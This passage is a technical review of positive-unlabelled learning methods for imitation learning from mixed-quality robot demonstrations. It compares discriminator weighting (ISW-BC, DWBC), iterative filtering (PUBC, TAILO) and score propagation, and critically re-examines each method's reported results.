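L is the training loss and τ measures how sharply it curves around its minimum, so the left side is an upper bound on the distance between θ* and θ̄. The margin Δ is the gap between the lowest good sum and the highest bad one, and ℓ limits how quickly that gap can close as θ changes, so the right side is how far θ can move before a bad sum could exceed a good one.

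Li and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether this inequality holds in practice, since τ and ℓ depend on the data. But they show that for a single feature, the ranking is right if and only if the feature's average in U lies on the bad side of its average in C. If C is a random sample of good behaviour, this always holds apart from sampling error, because the bad pairs shift U's average to their side.

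Weighting by a discriminator can fail if the clean set was chosen selectively. Suppose the only feature is speed towards the exit, which is negative for a walker moving away, and a reviewer approved only careful runs, with an average speed of 1. If 80% of U is good but faster steps averaging 3, and 20% is bad steps averaging −1, then U averages 2.2. The discriminator learns to score slower steps as cleaner, so it ranks steps away from the exit highest.

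When the ranking is right, the conference version shows how much the extra data are worth. The shortfall is then of order

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N_C + N_U/\mu},$$

where N_U is the number of unlabelled runs and μ is the largest factor by which clean demonstrators produce one of their own pairs more often than the others do. With μ = 20, 1,000 unlabelled runs are worth 50 clean ones, so the learner has the equivalent of 60 clean runs instead of 10. If the others never take some essential step, μ is infinite and the bound gives U no value.

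This guarantee doesn't fully cover how the method is used. It assumes strict separability, which rules out moves that good and bad walkers both make, such as the sideways steps in the maze. It also requires discarding every pair whose weight falls below a suitable threshold, but the experiments in the earlier version set that threshold to zero, so they kept every pair.

### Testing smoothness

Neural networks can come close to behaving like lookup tables. To prevent this, Li and colleagues added a *gradient penalty* to the discriminator's loss:

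$$\left(\lVert\nabla d(s,a)\rVert - 1\right)^2.$$

It penalises the discriminator when its output changes much faster or much slower than its input, so nearby pairs can't get very different scores. The penalty was also tried on DemoDICE, an earlier method whose weights balance matching the clean data against staying close to the pool. The table gives average scores over the four robots, with five training runs each.

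| Method | Penalty strength | Noisy-expert test | Full-replay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run only | – | 38 | 38 |
| All data, equal weights | – | 35 | 92 |
| Density-ratio weights | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| Density-ratio weights | 1 | 64 | 94 |
| Density-ratio weights | 10 | 57 | 93 |
| DemoDICE | 0 | 31 | 66 |
| DemoDICE | 1 | 40 | 94 |
| DemoDICE | 10 | 49 | 94 |

The smoothness penalty mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Without it, the density-ratio weights did worse than cloning the clean run alone in both tests, but with it they did at least as well as every alternative in the table.

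The score of 6 is also far below the 38 expected from the lookup-table result. The size of the pool may be one reason. A single clean run of 1,000 steps makes up about 0.1% of the pool, so a random batch of 256 steps contains a clean step only about a quarter of the time. If the discriminator gives nearly all the weight to clean steps, the policy learns almost nothing from most updates, and the rest depend on a single step.

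The noisy-expert test is better evidence for weighting than the full-replay test, where equal weights already scored 92 and even the best weights had little room to improve on that.

### DWBC and its weights

A year earlier, Xu and colleagues had introduced a different method, Discriminator-Weighted Behavioural Cloning (DWBC). It trains the discriminator and the policy together, updating the discriminator once for every 100 policy updates. The discriminator minimises the unbiased PU loss, with η set to 0.5 in every experiment. It takes as input the state, the action and log π(a|s), the extra input described earlier.

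The weights come from an adversarial idea. Besides cloning the clean set, the policy tries to increase the discriminator's loss, which Xu and colleagues expect to make the discriminator more robust. The exact condition for this contains an unknown factor, namely how strongly the discriminator's output responds to the policy. Xu and colleagues drop that factor, which leaves a cloning loss with these weights:

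$$\text{clean: } \alpha-\frac{\eta}{d(1-d)}, \qquad \text{unlabelled: } \frac{1}{1-d}.$$

The constant α sets the importance of cloning the clean set. It is 7.5 in the experiments. Xu and colleagues also clip d to between 0.1 and 0.9, which gives these values:

| Score d | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of an unlabelled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.94 | 10.00 |

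An unlabelled pair that looks certain to be bad still gets slightly more weight than it would in ordinary cloning, and at least a ninth of the weight of one that looks certain to be good. Among clean pairs, those with discriminator outputs closest to 0.5 get the largest weights.

The weight of a clean pair can also turn negative, and training then makes a good action less likely. This happens when d(1−d) is below η/α. With these settings η/α is 0.067, so the weight is negative for scores below 0.072 or above 0.928. Clipping keeps d out of both ranges, but if η rises above 0.675 while α stays at 7.5, clean pairs at the clipping limits get negative weights. Xu and colleagues state the method for any α of at least 1, but with α = 1 and η = 0.5 the weight is negative at every score.

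### DWBC's results on 36 tasks

Xu and colleagues used three designs with 12 tasks each:

- For four walking robots, they combined 10 expert runs with 1,000 runs of a random policy. They moved 30%, 60% or 90% of the expert data into U and kept the rest as C.
- For the same robots, they took recordings of mixed quality and picked out the 5% of runs with the highest return. Every second, fifth or tenth of these went into C, and everything else went into U.
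- For four tasks with a simulated robot hand, they divided 100 expert runs as in the first design and added 1,000 low-quality runs.

The experiments compared DWBC with cloning only the clean set, cloning all the data with equal weights, DemoDICE, ORIL and BCND. ORIL learns a reward from a discriminator and then applies offline reinforcement learning, which improves a policy using recorded data and rewards. BCND weights each action by its probability under a previously cloned policy, so it needs mostly good data. Training DWBC took 1 hour 44 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for plain cloning and 8 hours 40 minutes for ORIL.

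Xu and colleagues report that DWBC came first on 27 of the 36 tasks. It came first on 26 by the averages in their results table, including one tie: 11 of 12 with random runs, 5 of 12 with mixed recordings and 10 of 12 with the robot hand. DWBC beat cloning the clean set alone on 33 tasks. The table here shows a selection of these results, with the spread over five training runs. The percentages are the shares of expert data moved into U.

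| Task | Clean only | Equal weights | Best other method | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 90% | 24.2 ± 14.7 | 2.3 ± 6.5 | 59.5 ± 19.7 | 86.7 ± 15.1 |
| Ant, 90% | 11.1 ± 8.7 | 31.7 ± 6.8 | 31.8 ± 9.4 | 25.7 ± 10.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed, every tenth | 14.9 ± 0.9 | 33.0 ± 0.6 | 26.1 ± 1.9 | 27.8 ± 2.6 |
| Pen, 90% | 40.5 ± 8.6 | 13.2 ± 4.5 | 32.4 ± 7.2 | 93.4 ± 10.4 |
| Door, 30% | 31.0 ± 26.9 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.2 ± 3.9 |
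| Hammer, 90% | 18.5 ± 7.4 | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 14.2 ± 8.4 |

Counting first places overstates the evidence for DWBC. DWBC leads every rival by more than the sum of its own spread and the rival's in only 5 of the 26 tasks, and in one of those it scores 1.5 points against 0. That is a demanding standard for five training runs, but many of the leads are only a few points.

The methods that used unlabelled data lost most clearly on the door task. Cloning only the 70 expert runs scored 31.0, while every method that also used the 1,030 unlabelled runs scored 5.2 or less. But the expert-only score had a spread of 26.9 across training runs, so even this difference is uncertain.

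DWBC's minimum weight may have contributed. If the discriminator gave 0.9 to every good step and 0.1 to every bad one, bad steps would still carry a third of the total weight in the door task, where they make up 97% of U. But the same calculation gives 27% for the pen task with 90% moved, where DWBC had its largest lead, so the minimum weight can't be the whole explanation.

### Why Li and colleagues disagree

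In Li and colleagues' tests, DWBC scored 62 with noisy experts but only 44 with the full replay, where equal weights scored 92. They conclude that DWBC works well in only one of the two settings. They explain that a discriminator that takes log π as an input doesn't necessarily estimate how often pairs occur, so DWBC's weights are no longer tied to the density ratio. The conference version adds that such weights may fail to recover the expert's policy even with unlimited data.

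The argument about the input is weak, because for any fixed policy the extra input leaves the ideal score at ηc/u, a constant multiple of the density ratio. With that score, the subtraction in the clean weight exactly cancels the unlabelled weight:

$$c\,\frac{\eta}{d(1-d)} = \frac{u}{1-d} \quad\text{when}\quad d=\frac{\eta c}{u}.$$

What remains is αc, so DWBC clones the clean distribution, just as ISW-BC does.

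The claim about unlimited data is still right, because the cancellation holds only for scores between the clipping limits. Nothing cancels the weight of 1.11 on a pair that never occurs in the clean data. The table shows the results of applying both methods, with ideal scores, to the original maze example, where a fifth of the moves in U are good and good walkers never step back.

| Move | Good walkers | ISW-BC | DWBC, η = 0.2 (true) | DWBC, η = 0.5 |
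|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 60% | 60% | 54% | 39% |
| Sideways | 40% | 40% | 37% | 49% |
| Back | 0% | 0% | 9% | 12% |

DWBC steps back 9% of the time even with the correct η. With the η that Xu and colleagues used throughout, it also steps sideways more often than forward. Removing the clipping wouldn't solve this, because the unlabelled weight is 1 even at d = 0. Without clipping, the clean weight could also turn negative.

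A different feature of DWBC probably explains the full-replay result. DWBC averages its loss over C and U separately, so the size of each set doesn't affect its total weight. If the discriminator gives 0.9 to the single clean run and 0.1 to everything else, that run gets 1.94/(1.94 + 1.11), or 64%, of the total weight, compared with about 0.1% under equal weighting. DWBC would then mostly be cloning one run, which fits its score of 44, close to the 38 for that run alone.

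The noisy-expert test shows little overall difference between the methods. Li and colleagues' method scored higher overall, 64 to 62, but only because of HalfCheetah. DWBC had the higher return on the other three robots.

Their comparison also mixes two changes, the weighting rule and the gradient penalty. They tuned DWBC and found that its default settings worked well, but they report penalty results only for their own method and DemoDICE. The penalty raised DemoDICE's score from 66 to 94 in the full-replay test. Without it, their own method scored 6, compared with 44 for DWBC. A fair test of the weighting rules would use equally smooth discriminators for all three methods.

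The two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. In Xu and colleagues' experiments too, DWBC was weakest on recordings of mixed quality, and cloning with equal weights did better on HalfCheetah when C held a fifth or a tenth of the best runs. DWBC seems best suited to a U made up almost entirely of easily recognised bad behaviour. ISW-BC has the more defensible target, provided its discriminator is smooth. Yue and colleagues adopted ISW-BC's weighting for the weighted cloning in their method.

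### When the clean set is tiny

Yoon and Seo argue that a large difference in size between C and U distorts the discriminator itself. If U has β times as many examples and each example counts equally in the loss, the ideal output is

$$\frac{c}{c+\beta u}.$$

With 10,000 clean examples and a million unlabelled ones, a pair that is equally common in both sets scores 0.01 instead of 0.5.

This distortion matters for a threshold but not necessarily for weighted cloning. The odds of the distorted output are c/(βu), so every weight shrinks by the same factor and the ideal policy stays the same. Discriminators that average over each set separately, such as those of Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, don't have the distortion.

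Clipping can bring the problem back. Yoon and Seo clip the output to between 0.01 and 0.99. At β = 100, every pair that is no more common in C than in U would be at or below the lower limit, so all these pairs would get the same weight.

The lack of clean examples is a more serious problem, because it makes memorisation easy and estimates of the density ratio unreliable. Yoon and Seo add a term that pulls the discriminator towards a rough estimate made in advance:

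1. Clone one policy from C and another from U, to estimate how likely each action is in each set.
2. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the states in each set, to estimate how common each state is.
3. Multiply the two estimates to get densities p_C and p_U, and penalise the squared distance between the discriminator's output and p_C/(p_C + p_U).

The penalty weakens as training proceeds, since the estimate is most useful early on. Yoon and Seo added it to ISW-BC with 10,000 expert examples:

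| Robot | ISW-BC | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and correcting the imbalance may not have caused them. Bell curves are smooth, so the term may help for the same reason as the gradient penalty. The term also relies on estimating two densities separately and dividing one by the other, which Li and colleagues rejected as intractable for data with many dimensions. Yoon and Seo acknowledge that their estimates need unlabelled runs that cover the non-expert states fairly evenly.

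Another response is to enlarge the clean set artificially. Sun, He and colleagues (2023) note in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* that methods like DWBC tend to overfit when expert data are very limited. Their method, OILCA, learns a model of how states change, including the effect of hidden variations in the environment. The model takes a state and action from U and generates a possible next state. A policy cloned from the original clean set then chooses an action for that state, and OILCA adds the new pair to C before DWBC training starts.

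Sun and colleagues report that OILCA significantly outperforms a range of earlier methods on two sets of simulated tasks. The generated pairs make C harder to memorise, but they contain no new evidence about what an expert would do. In a side room that no clean run entered, the cloned policy's choice is a guess, which OILCA labels as expert behaviour.

### Resampling with a PU classifier

Yang and Pajarinen's reachability method uses PU weights to change how often training pairs each action with each possible goal, rather than to weight recorded actions by their resemblance to a clean set. Many random pairings are impossible because the action can't lead to the goal, and an algorithm that partly imitates the recorded actions learns from these pairings that the action suits the goal.

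Nobody has to review their positives, because any goal the robot reached later in a recording was reachable. Each training batch can therefore contain as many positives as unlabelled examples, which avoids the shortage of clean data.

Yang and Pajarinen combined the method with several offline reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows average returns over ten training runs for TD3BC, which trains a policy to both maximise reward and imitate the data. The recordings mixed expert and random runs.

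| Expert share | Pushing an object: uniform goals | Pushing: weighted goals | Rotating a block: uniform goals | Rotating: weighted goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.2 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| 30% | 11.8 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 27.4 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 17.5 |

Yang and Pajarinen conclude that the benefit diminishes when expert data are scarce. That is true of rotating the block, but for pushing the gain grew from 6 points to almost 24. The benefit also depends on the algorithm. With 10% expert data, MCQ, another offline method, scored 31.8 on pushing without weighting and only 33.1 with it.

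They also compared four ways of weighting the data for TD3BC, and their own had the highest return on every task. In a small maze, they plotted the weights that three of the methods gave to possible goals. A method based on density ratios gave high weights to some goals that were clearly out of reach and low weights to some that were reachable.

The reachability weights differ by a factor of at most 2.7, compared with 9 among unlabelled pairs in DWBC and up to 101 in the ISW-BC example. So a mild preference can produce large gains when bad training examples are very common. Such mild weights may not be enough for cloning, though, because TD3BC also learns from rewards, which can correct some of what it imitates, while a cloned policy learns only from the actions and their weights.

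## Filtering demonstrations in rounds

The weighted methods train a discriminator without any confirmed bad examples. Another family of methods uses a classifier to pick the unlabelled data with the most extreme scores, treats that data as labelled, and trains a new classifier on it. Researchers call this *self-training* and the labels *pseudo-labels*.

Filtering in PU learning often uses a *two-step method*, which finds unlabelled examples that are almost certainly bad, then trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the clean ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) applies this method to demonstrations to learn which situations a robot must avoid. Its first step ranks unlabelled data by distance to the nearest demonstrated examples and labels the most distant as forbidden. In the maze,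 that rule would label the way out of the side room as bad, because no clean run goes near it.

### PUBC: growing the clean set

Positive Unlabelled Behavioural Cloning (PUBC) looks for more good runs instead of failures. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, start from seed examples amounting to 0.1–0.4% of the mixed data and repeat four steps:

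1. Make artificial bad examples by pairing states with actions that don't belong to them. The states and actions come from the current clean set, the mixed data or a random number generator. Each artificial pair must differ from the recorded ones.
2. Train three new classifiers, each on a random sample of the clean set and an equal number of artificial pairs.
3. Average each classifier's scores over each run. Accept a run if at least two of the three averages reach a threshold.
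4. Replace the clean set with the accepted runs. Stop when no more than about 2% of the membership changes between rounds.

Plain cloning on the final set then produces the policy. To set the threshold in step 3, the method fits a curve to the histogram of run scores and chooses the dip at the highest score, on the assumption that the peak above it consists mostly of expert runs.

PUBC needs no estimate of η and never labels a real run as bad, so good runs in U don't become false negatives. But this also means its classifiers never train on real mistakes. They learn whether an action fits its state, so they may accept the actions of a consistent but mediocre demonstrator. The method also suits continuous actions better than discrete ones. For example, if the demonstrations in a maze include every move at every position, the rule in step 1 leaves no artificial pairs.

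The main tests used a three-fingered robot that pushes or lifts a cube, both in simulation and in reality. The data came from a competition, whose organisers later disclosed which policy had recorded each run. This let Wang, McCarthy and colleagues count the errors in each round of the lifting task:

| Round | Expert runs accepted | Other runs accepted | Expert runs missed | Wrong share of accepted runs |
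|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 998 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1,005 | 97 | 193 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1,195 | 37 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1,194 | 9 | 4 | 0.7% |

The second round admitted most of the expert runs, along with many wrong ones. The next two rounds could remove nearly all the wrong runs because step 4 replaces the clean set instead of adding to it.

The final filter was far more accurate than the two standard PU losses, especially on the robot data. The ant and humanoid rows each show an average over four simulated datasets.

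| Data | Unbiased loss | Non-negative loss | PUBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, simulated | 82.5% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| Lifting, real | 69.4% | 64.8% | 99.2% |
| Pushing, simulated | 94.3% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Pushing, real | 88.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Ant | 98.9% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Humanoid | 92.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |

This comparison is unfair to the PU losses. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues set η to 0.004 for both, although about half of the lifting runs were good. At 0.004 the correction nearly vanishes, and the loss treats almost all of U as bad. The table therefore shows that PUBC works on these data, but not that rounds of filtering beat a PU loss with a sensible η.

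The policies cloned from the filtered data also did well. These scores are averages over three training runs, on a scale where higher is better:

| Task | Average of the data | Clone everything | Clone the half with the most reward | DWBC | PUBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, simulated | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Lifting, real | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pushing, simulated | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
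| Pushing, real | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, two experts, weak agent and noise | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

PUBC beat DWBC on 11 of 12 datasets and had the highest score of any method on 7. On the real-robot pushing task, keeping the half of the runs with the most reward worked as well as PUBC. That filter needs rewards, but PUBC also used them on the robot tasks, where its seeds were the 0.4% of runs with the highest return. The robot results therefore don't show how well PUBC works when someone picks the seeds without seeing rewards. In the ant and humanoid experiments, the seeds came from a known expert.

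The accuracy figures measure how well the filter identifies who recorded a run, not how good the run was. One humanoid dataset mixed runs from two experts with similar average returns, 5,725 and 5,330, with the second expert's runs counted as negatives. PUBC separated the two with 99.7% accuracy. Discarding the second expert's runs raised the score from 0.69 to 0.85, probably because cloning two styles at once can produce an average that matches neither. But the same filter would also discard good behaviour that the seeds don't represent, including rare recoveries.

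Labelling whole runs also suited these data because each run came from a single policy. If a maze run mixed efficient stretches with a wrong turn, this approach would keep or discard the entire run.

### TAILO: picking out the failures

Yan and colleagues' method, TAILO (Trajectory-Aware Imitation Learning from Observations), retrains only once. The second discriminator is trained with the 80% of runs that the first one scored lowest as "safe" failures. Both discriminators score states alone, so the clean set doesn't need to contain actions.

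Yan and colleagues don't pick safe successes the same way. A run with one useful stretch may have a mediocre average score because of the rest, whereas an irrelevant run probably scores low throughout.

Labelling a fixed 80% of runs as failures can still be wrong. If half of the runs were good, at least 30 of every 80 labelled failures would be good runs, however accurate the ranking. In the point-maze test, a quarter of the runs were good, so the rule labelled at least a fifth of those good runs as failures. TAILO still did slightly better than competing methods in that test.

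The second discriminator's state scores d become weights for cloning. Each action's weight adds up the scores of its own state and all later states in the run:

$$W(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{j}\left(\frac{d(s_{i+j})}{1-d(s_{i+j})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent α is 1.25, and the discount γ is 0.998 in most tests. The sum continues past the end of a recording by repeating the last state.

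Suppose two maze runs begin with ten states that each score 0.5. One run then stays in states that score 0.9, and the other in states that score 0.1. The first action gets a weight of about 7,650 in the first run and 41 in the second, although the discriminator gives both starting states the same score. This weighting helps with early expert steps that don't resemble the clean set, but like the method of Yue and colleagues, it also rewards wrong turns that end well. If the walker is back on the main route ten steps later, the wrong turn gets at least 98% of the weight of the step that led back.

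Yan and colleagues tested TAILO on incomplete data from four simulated walking robots. In one series of tests, they removed between 5% and 50% of the unlabelled steps. In another, they kept only the beginning and end of the single clean run, such as its first and last 50 steps. TAILO was the most stable method in both series, and it often did about as well with the shortened clean run as with the whole one.

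SMODICE and LobsDICE, two of the methods compared with TAILO, often collapsed when unlabelled steps were missing. They estimate a long-term value for each state by balancing it against the value of the next recorded state. If a step is missing, one of these values has nothing to balance it and can grow without limit. TAILO doesn't estimate such values, and removing steps evenly from every run hardly changes the relative size of its sums. The test therefore favoured TAILO's design, and long gaps in only some runs would have been harder for it to handle.

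These results are weak evidence for or against retraining on picked examples, since the PU technique was the least important part of the design. TAILO did much worse when Yan and colleagues set γ to zero, which makes each action's weight depend only on the state where it was taken. Even so, dropping PU learning altogether made the method fail on the hopper when the clean run had only its first and last 50 steps.

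### How errors carry over to the next round

When good items are rare, many of the items a classifier accepts can be bad even if it rejects nearly all the bad ones. Suppose 5% of 10,000 unlabelled items are good, and a classifier accepts 90% of the good items and 2% of the bad ones. It accepts 450 good items and 190 bad ones, so about 30% of the next round's new positives are bad. If half of the items were good, the same classifier would accept 4,500 good items and 100 bad ones, and only about 2% of the new positives would be bad.

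PUBC benefited from this difference. Its second round on the lifting task accepted 84% of the expert runs and 8% of the others. Non-expert runs made up 9% of those it accepted, but at the same acceptance rates they would have made up 65% if only 5% of the data were expert runs. Nobody knows whether the later rounds would have recovered from that.

The next round's result depends on which bad items were accepted. Suppose the 640 accepted items replace the clean set, and a new discriminator learns to distinguish them from all of U. The density ratio for any kind of behaviour is then the fraction of that behaviour in U that the last round accepted, divided by the overall acceptance rate of 6.4%. A discriminator that fitted this ratio perfectly would only reproduce the last round's decisions. As with density-ratio weights, any improvement has to come from generalisation or new information.

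If the 190 errors are scattered, with about 2% of every kind of mistake accepted, the next round can remove nearly all of them through generalisation. The density ratio is 0.9/0.064, or about 14, for good behaviour and about 0.3 for each kind of mistake, so a discriminator that is too smooth to memorise single items will give mistakes low scores.

The 190 errors could instead be all the occurrences of one mistake, such as entering a side room that looks like the main route. In that case, the last round accepted 100% of them, so the mistake's ratio is about 16, higher than that of good behaviour. The next round accepts the mistake again, and the number of wrong labels can stay the same or grow as similar mistakes are accepted too.

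The same rule applies to the 50 good items that the classifier missed. If they are scattered, they can return in the next round, as most of the 998 missed expert runs did in the lifting task. If they are instead all of the walkers who passed an obstacle on the right, their ratio is zero, and a discriminator that recognises passing on the right will keep rejecting them. Training on rejected items as failures makes this worse.

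*Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) calls this feedback by its standard name, *confirmation bias*. A network overfits to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, and training on them makes its outputs worse. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) describes an example from detecting sea creatures in images where people had labelled only some of the creatures. A model trained on another model's detections found more creatures and scored better on local validation, but it located them less precisely. The researchers left pseudo-labelling out of their final system because it reinforced systematic errors.

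Negatives picked by rank can include more good examples than a random sample would. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier method that treats unlabelled examples within a chosen range of ranks as bad. If the aim is to avoid false alarms, that range lies near the top of the ranking, because high-scoring bad examples cause the false alarms. Good examples are also most common there. Kumagai and colleagues instead subtract the good share, as the PU loss does, so they don't need to pick negatives.

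### Testing the safeguards

A stricter threshold reduces the number of wrong positives. In the example with 5% good items, a threshold that accepts half of the good items and 0.1% of the bad ones lets in 250 good items and about 10 bad ones, so about 4% of the accepted items are wrong.

Pan and colleagues tested stricter and looser selection on a simulated ant. Their method first infers quality from differences between demonstrators, then repeatedly relabels the data while the learner practises, each time keeping a fixed share of the pairs as presumed good.

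| Actual good share | Share kept | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5,888 |
| 10% | 10% | 5,932 |
| 10% | 15% | 3,663 |
| 10% | 20% | 1,757 |
| 50% | 10% | 5,404 |
| 50% | 30% | 5,809 |
| 50% | 50% | 6,085 |
| 50% | 55% | 4,109 |
| 50% | 70% | 2,383 |

Keeping too few pairs reduced performance only a little, but keeping slightly more than the true share of good pairs reduced it a lot. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because results just above the true share varied by about 2,000 between training runs. A more important limitation is that all the good pairs came from one policy, so a strict filter had no unusual good style to remove. The experiment supports strict selection when good behaviour is uniform, but it doesn't test how much strict selection harms performance when good behaviour varies.

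In the same study, relabelling seemed to correct errors very effectively. When 3,000 of 30,000 pairs were good, the initial scorer accepted almost all of them along with about 2,900 bad ones, and relabelling reduced the bad ones to 53. The return was 5,932 with relabelling and 3,316 without it.

However, relabelling also added new information to training by using the learner's own early behaviour as negative examples. The method also switched from accepting every pair that scored above 0.5 to keeping the top 10%, which was the true share of good pairs. If the initial scorer already ranked good pairs above bad ones, keeping the top 10% would have removed the errors on its own.

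Adaptive thresholds mattered even more for PUBC. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, its training collapsed on both real-robot datasets, though accuracy on the four humanoid datasets did not change. The adaptive rule works when expert runs form a visible peak in the histogram. If they make up only 5% of the data, that peak may be too small to find.

Ensembles reduce errors if their members make different ones. If three classifiers each independently accept 90% of good items and 2% of bad ones, a majority vote accepts 486 good items and 11 bad ones in the running example. Bad items then make up 2% of the accepted set, compared with 30% for a single classifier. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote accepts the same items as a single classifier would.

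PUBC's classifiers all train on samples from the same clean set, so they probably share any systematic error. Voting still raised accuracy from 92.8% to 99.2% on real lifting data and from 91.0% to 99.0% on the most mixed humanoid data. It made no difference on three of the six datasets tested.

PUBC trains new classifiers in every round, so old network weights can't carry errors forward, but the accepted runs still can. Keeping the original seeds in the clean set would preserve some trusted evidence. In the lifting task, though, the seeds were only about ten runs, or less than 1% of the runs accepted in the second round, so they would need extra weight to have much influence. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues don't test this, but they show that the seeds matter at the start. When the seeds made up 0.1% of the data instead of 0.4%, training collapsed on three of the six datasets.

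Methods that only add examples have less chance to recover from mistakes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) adds a fixed number of examples to both its positive and its negative set each round. In the running example, a method that added 100 positives per round would run out of good items within five rounds, even if it made no mistakes. A method with a fixed growth rate therefore needs a reliable stopping rule.

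Pan and colleagues restart their initial training from new random values if the demonstrators' estimated skill levels are nearly identical. They interpret this as a sign that the scorer has become overconfident and failed to distinguish the demonstrators. The check can catch this failure, but it would also reject correct estimates if the demonstrators really were equally skilled, and it can't detect estimates that are spread out but wrong.

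Stopping early helps when errors build up over time. Pan and colleagues stop relabelling once fewer than 30 examples change per round for five rounds. Without this rule, the ant's return fell from 6,085 to 2,130 when half of the data were good, and from 5,932 to 1,018 when a tenth were. PUBC also stops when its selection becomes stable, but a stable selection can still be wrong because a systematic error can repeat in every round.

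The PU benchmark by Wang, Wu and colleagues shows that it is difficult to choose when to stop without labelled failures. The table compares the non-negative loss with three methods that select examples during training, including the fix for clean examples in U. It gives accuracy on the two photograph tasks when the experimenters chose the training checkpoint using only clean and unlabelled data, and when they used true labels.

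| Method | Task 1, no true labels | Task 1, true labels | Task 2, no true labels | Task 2, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic-PU | 50.2% | 81.8% | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| Robust-PU | 85.6% | 85.9% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| Method of Garg and colleagues | 85.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Non-negative loss | 85.5% | 86.4% | 77.7% | 79.4% |

Two of the selection methods work about as well as the non-negative loss, so selecting examples helps little or not at all here. Holistic-PU does no better on task 1 than calling every photograph positive when its checkpoint is chosen without true labels, but it scores 82% when true labels are used to choose the checkpoint. A published result for a method like this can therefore depend on labelled failures that an imitation learner doesn't have.

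## Passing scores from groups of actions to single actions

PUBC and TAILO both label whole runs, but a person's run usually mixes good and bad stretches. Suppose a maze run has 100 steps, of which 80 are efficient and 20 lead into a dead end. Keeping the run teaches the policy 20 bad steps, and discarding it wastes 80 good ones. Giving the run a weight between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this, because it reduces the influence of good and bad steps equally.

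Scoring single steps avoids mixing good and bad steps, but each step provides little evidence. Suppose a run of 100 steps includes a 20-step dead end. The true score is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the scorer adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 then mislabels about 16 steps, only slightly fewer than the 20 mislabelled by keeping the whole run. Averaging the scores over blocks of ten steps cuts the standard deviation to 0.16. This removes nearly all the errors if the dead end fills exactly two blocks, but if it starts and ends in the middle of a block, about ten steps are still mislabelled.

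Averaging also relies on the errors being independent. If a scorer misclassifies the side room as part of the main route, it scores every step there wrongly, so averaging over longer blocks doesn't help. A single step can also be ambiguous without context. If the state doesn't record where the walker has been, a step back could be a retreat from a dead end or the start of a detour.

*Score propagation* is meant to combine the two levels. Some methods learn from scored examples how to score the rest, and others score a group of actions and pass that score to the actions in it.

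### Extending human scores to unscored steps

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, start from confidence scores for part of the data, where each score r is the probability that a state-action pair came from an optimal policy. They suggest getting scores by asking several people whether the behaviour is optimal and using the share who say yes, or by asking one person for a rating in steps of 0.1. They argue that judging is easier than performing, so basketball fans could rate plays they couldn't make themselves.

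The scores are introduced as judgements of whole trajectories, but the mathematics gives each state-action pair its own score. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out a similar problem with preferences between behaviours, where it is unclear which parts of a behaviour earned the preference. Suppose half of the maze runs enter the side room, and people rate these runs 0.5 and the others 0.9. If every step inherits its run's rating, a discriminator learns the average rating of the runs that contain the step. The wrong turn into the room gets 0.5 and a step that every run takes gets 0.7, which is the right order. But the steps out of the room also occur only in runs that entered it, so they get the same 0.5 as the wrong turn, even though they correct it.

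With a score for each pair, the loss is easy to derive. A pair that is good with probability r should contribute −r log d − (1−r) log(1−d). The part of this without r, −log(1−d), can be averaged over any pairs from the same pool, scored or not. Wu and colleagues therefore compute a share β of it on the unscored pairs U:

$$L(d) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\left[-r\log d-(1-\beta-r)\log(1-d)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{U}\left[-\log(1-d)\right].$$

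At β = 1, this is the unbiased PU loss, except that an average over scored pairs, weighted by r, replaces η times the average over the clean set. The mean score estimates η, so the method doesn't need a separate estimate. It doesn't need a clean set either, but the scored pairs must be a random sample of the pool.

With this formula, the loss again has no lower bound. Wu and colleagues set β to the unscored share of the data, which was 0.8 in their experiments. The coefficient of −log(1−d) is then 0.2 − r, which is negative for every pair whose score r is above 0.2. The loss sometimes fell below zero and overfitting followed, which they fixed by using the lower bound from Kiryo and colleagues.

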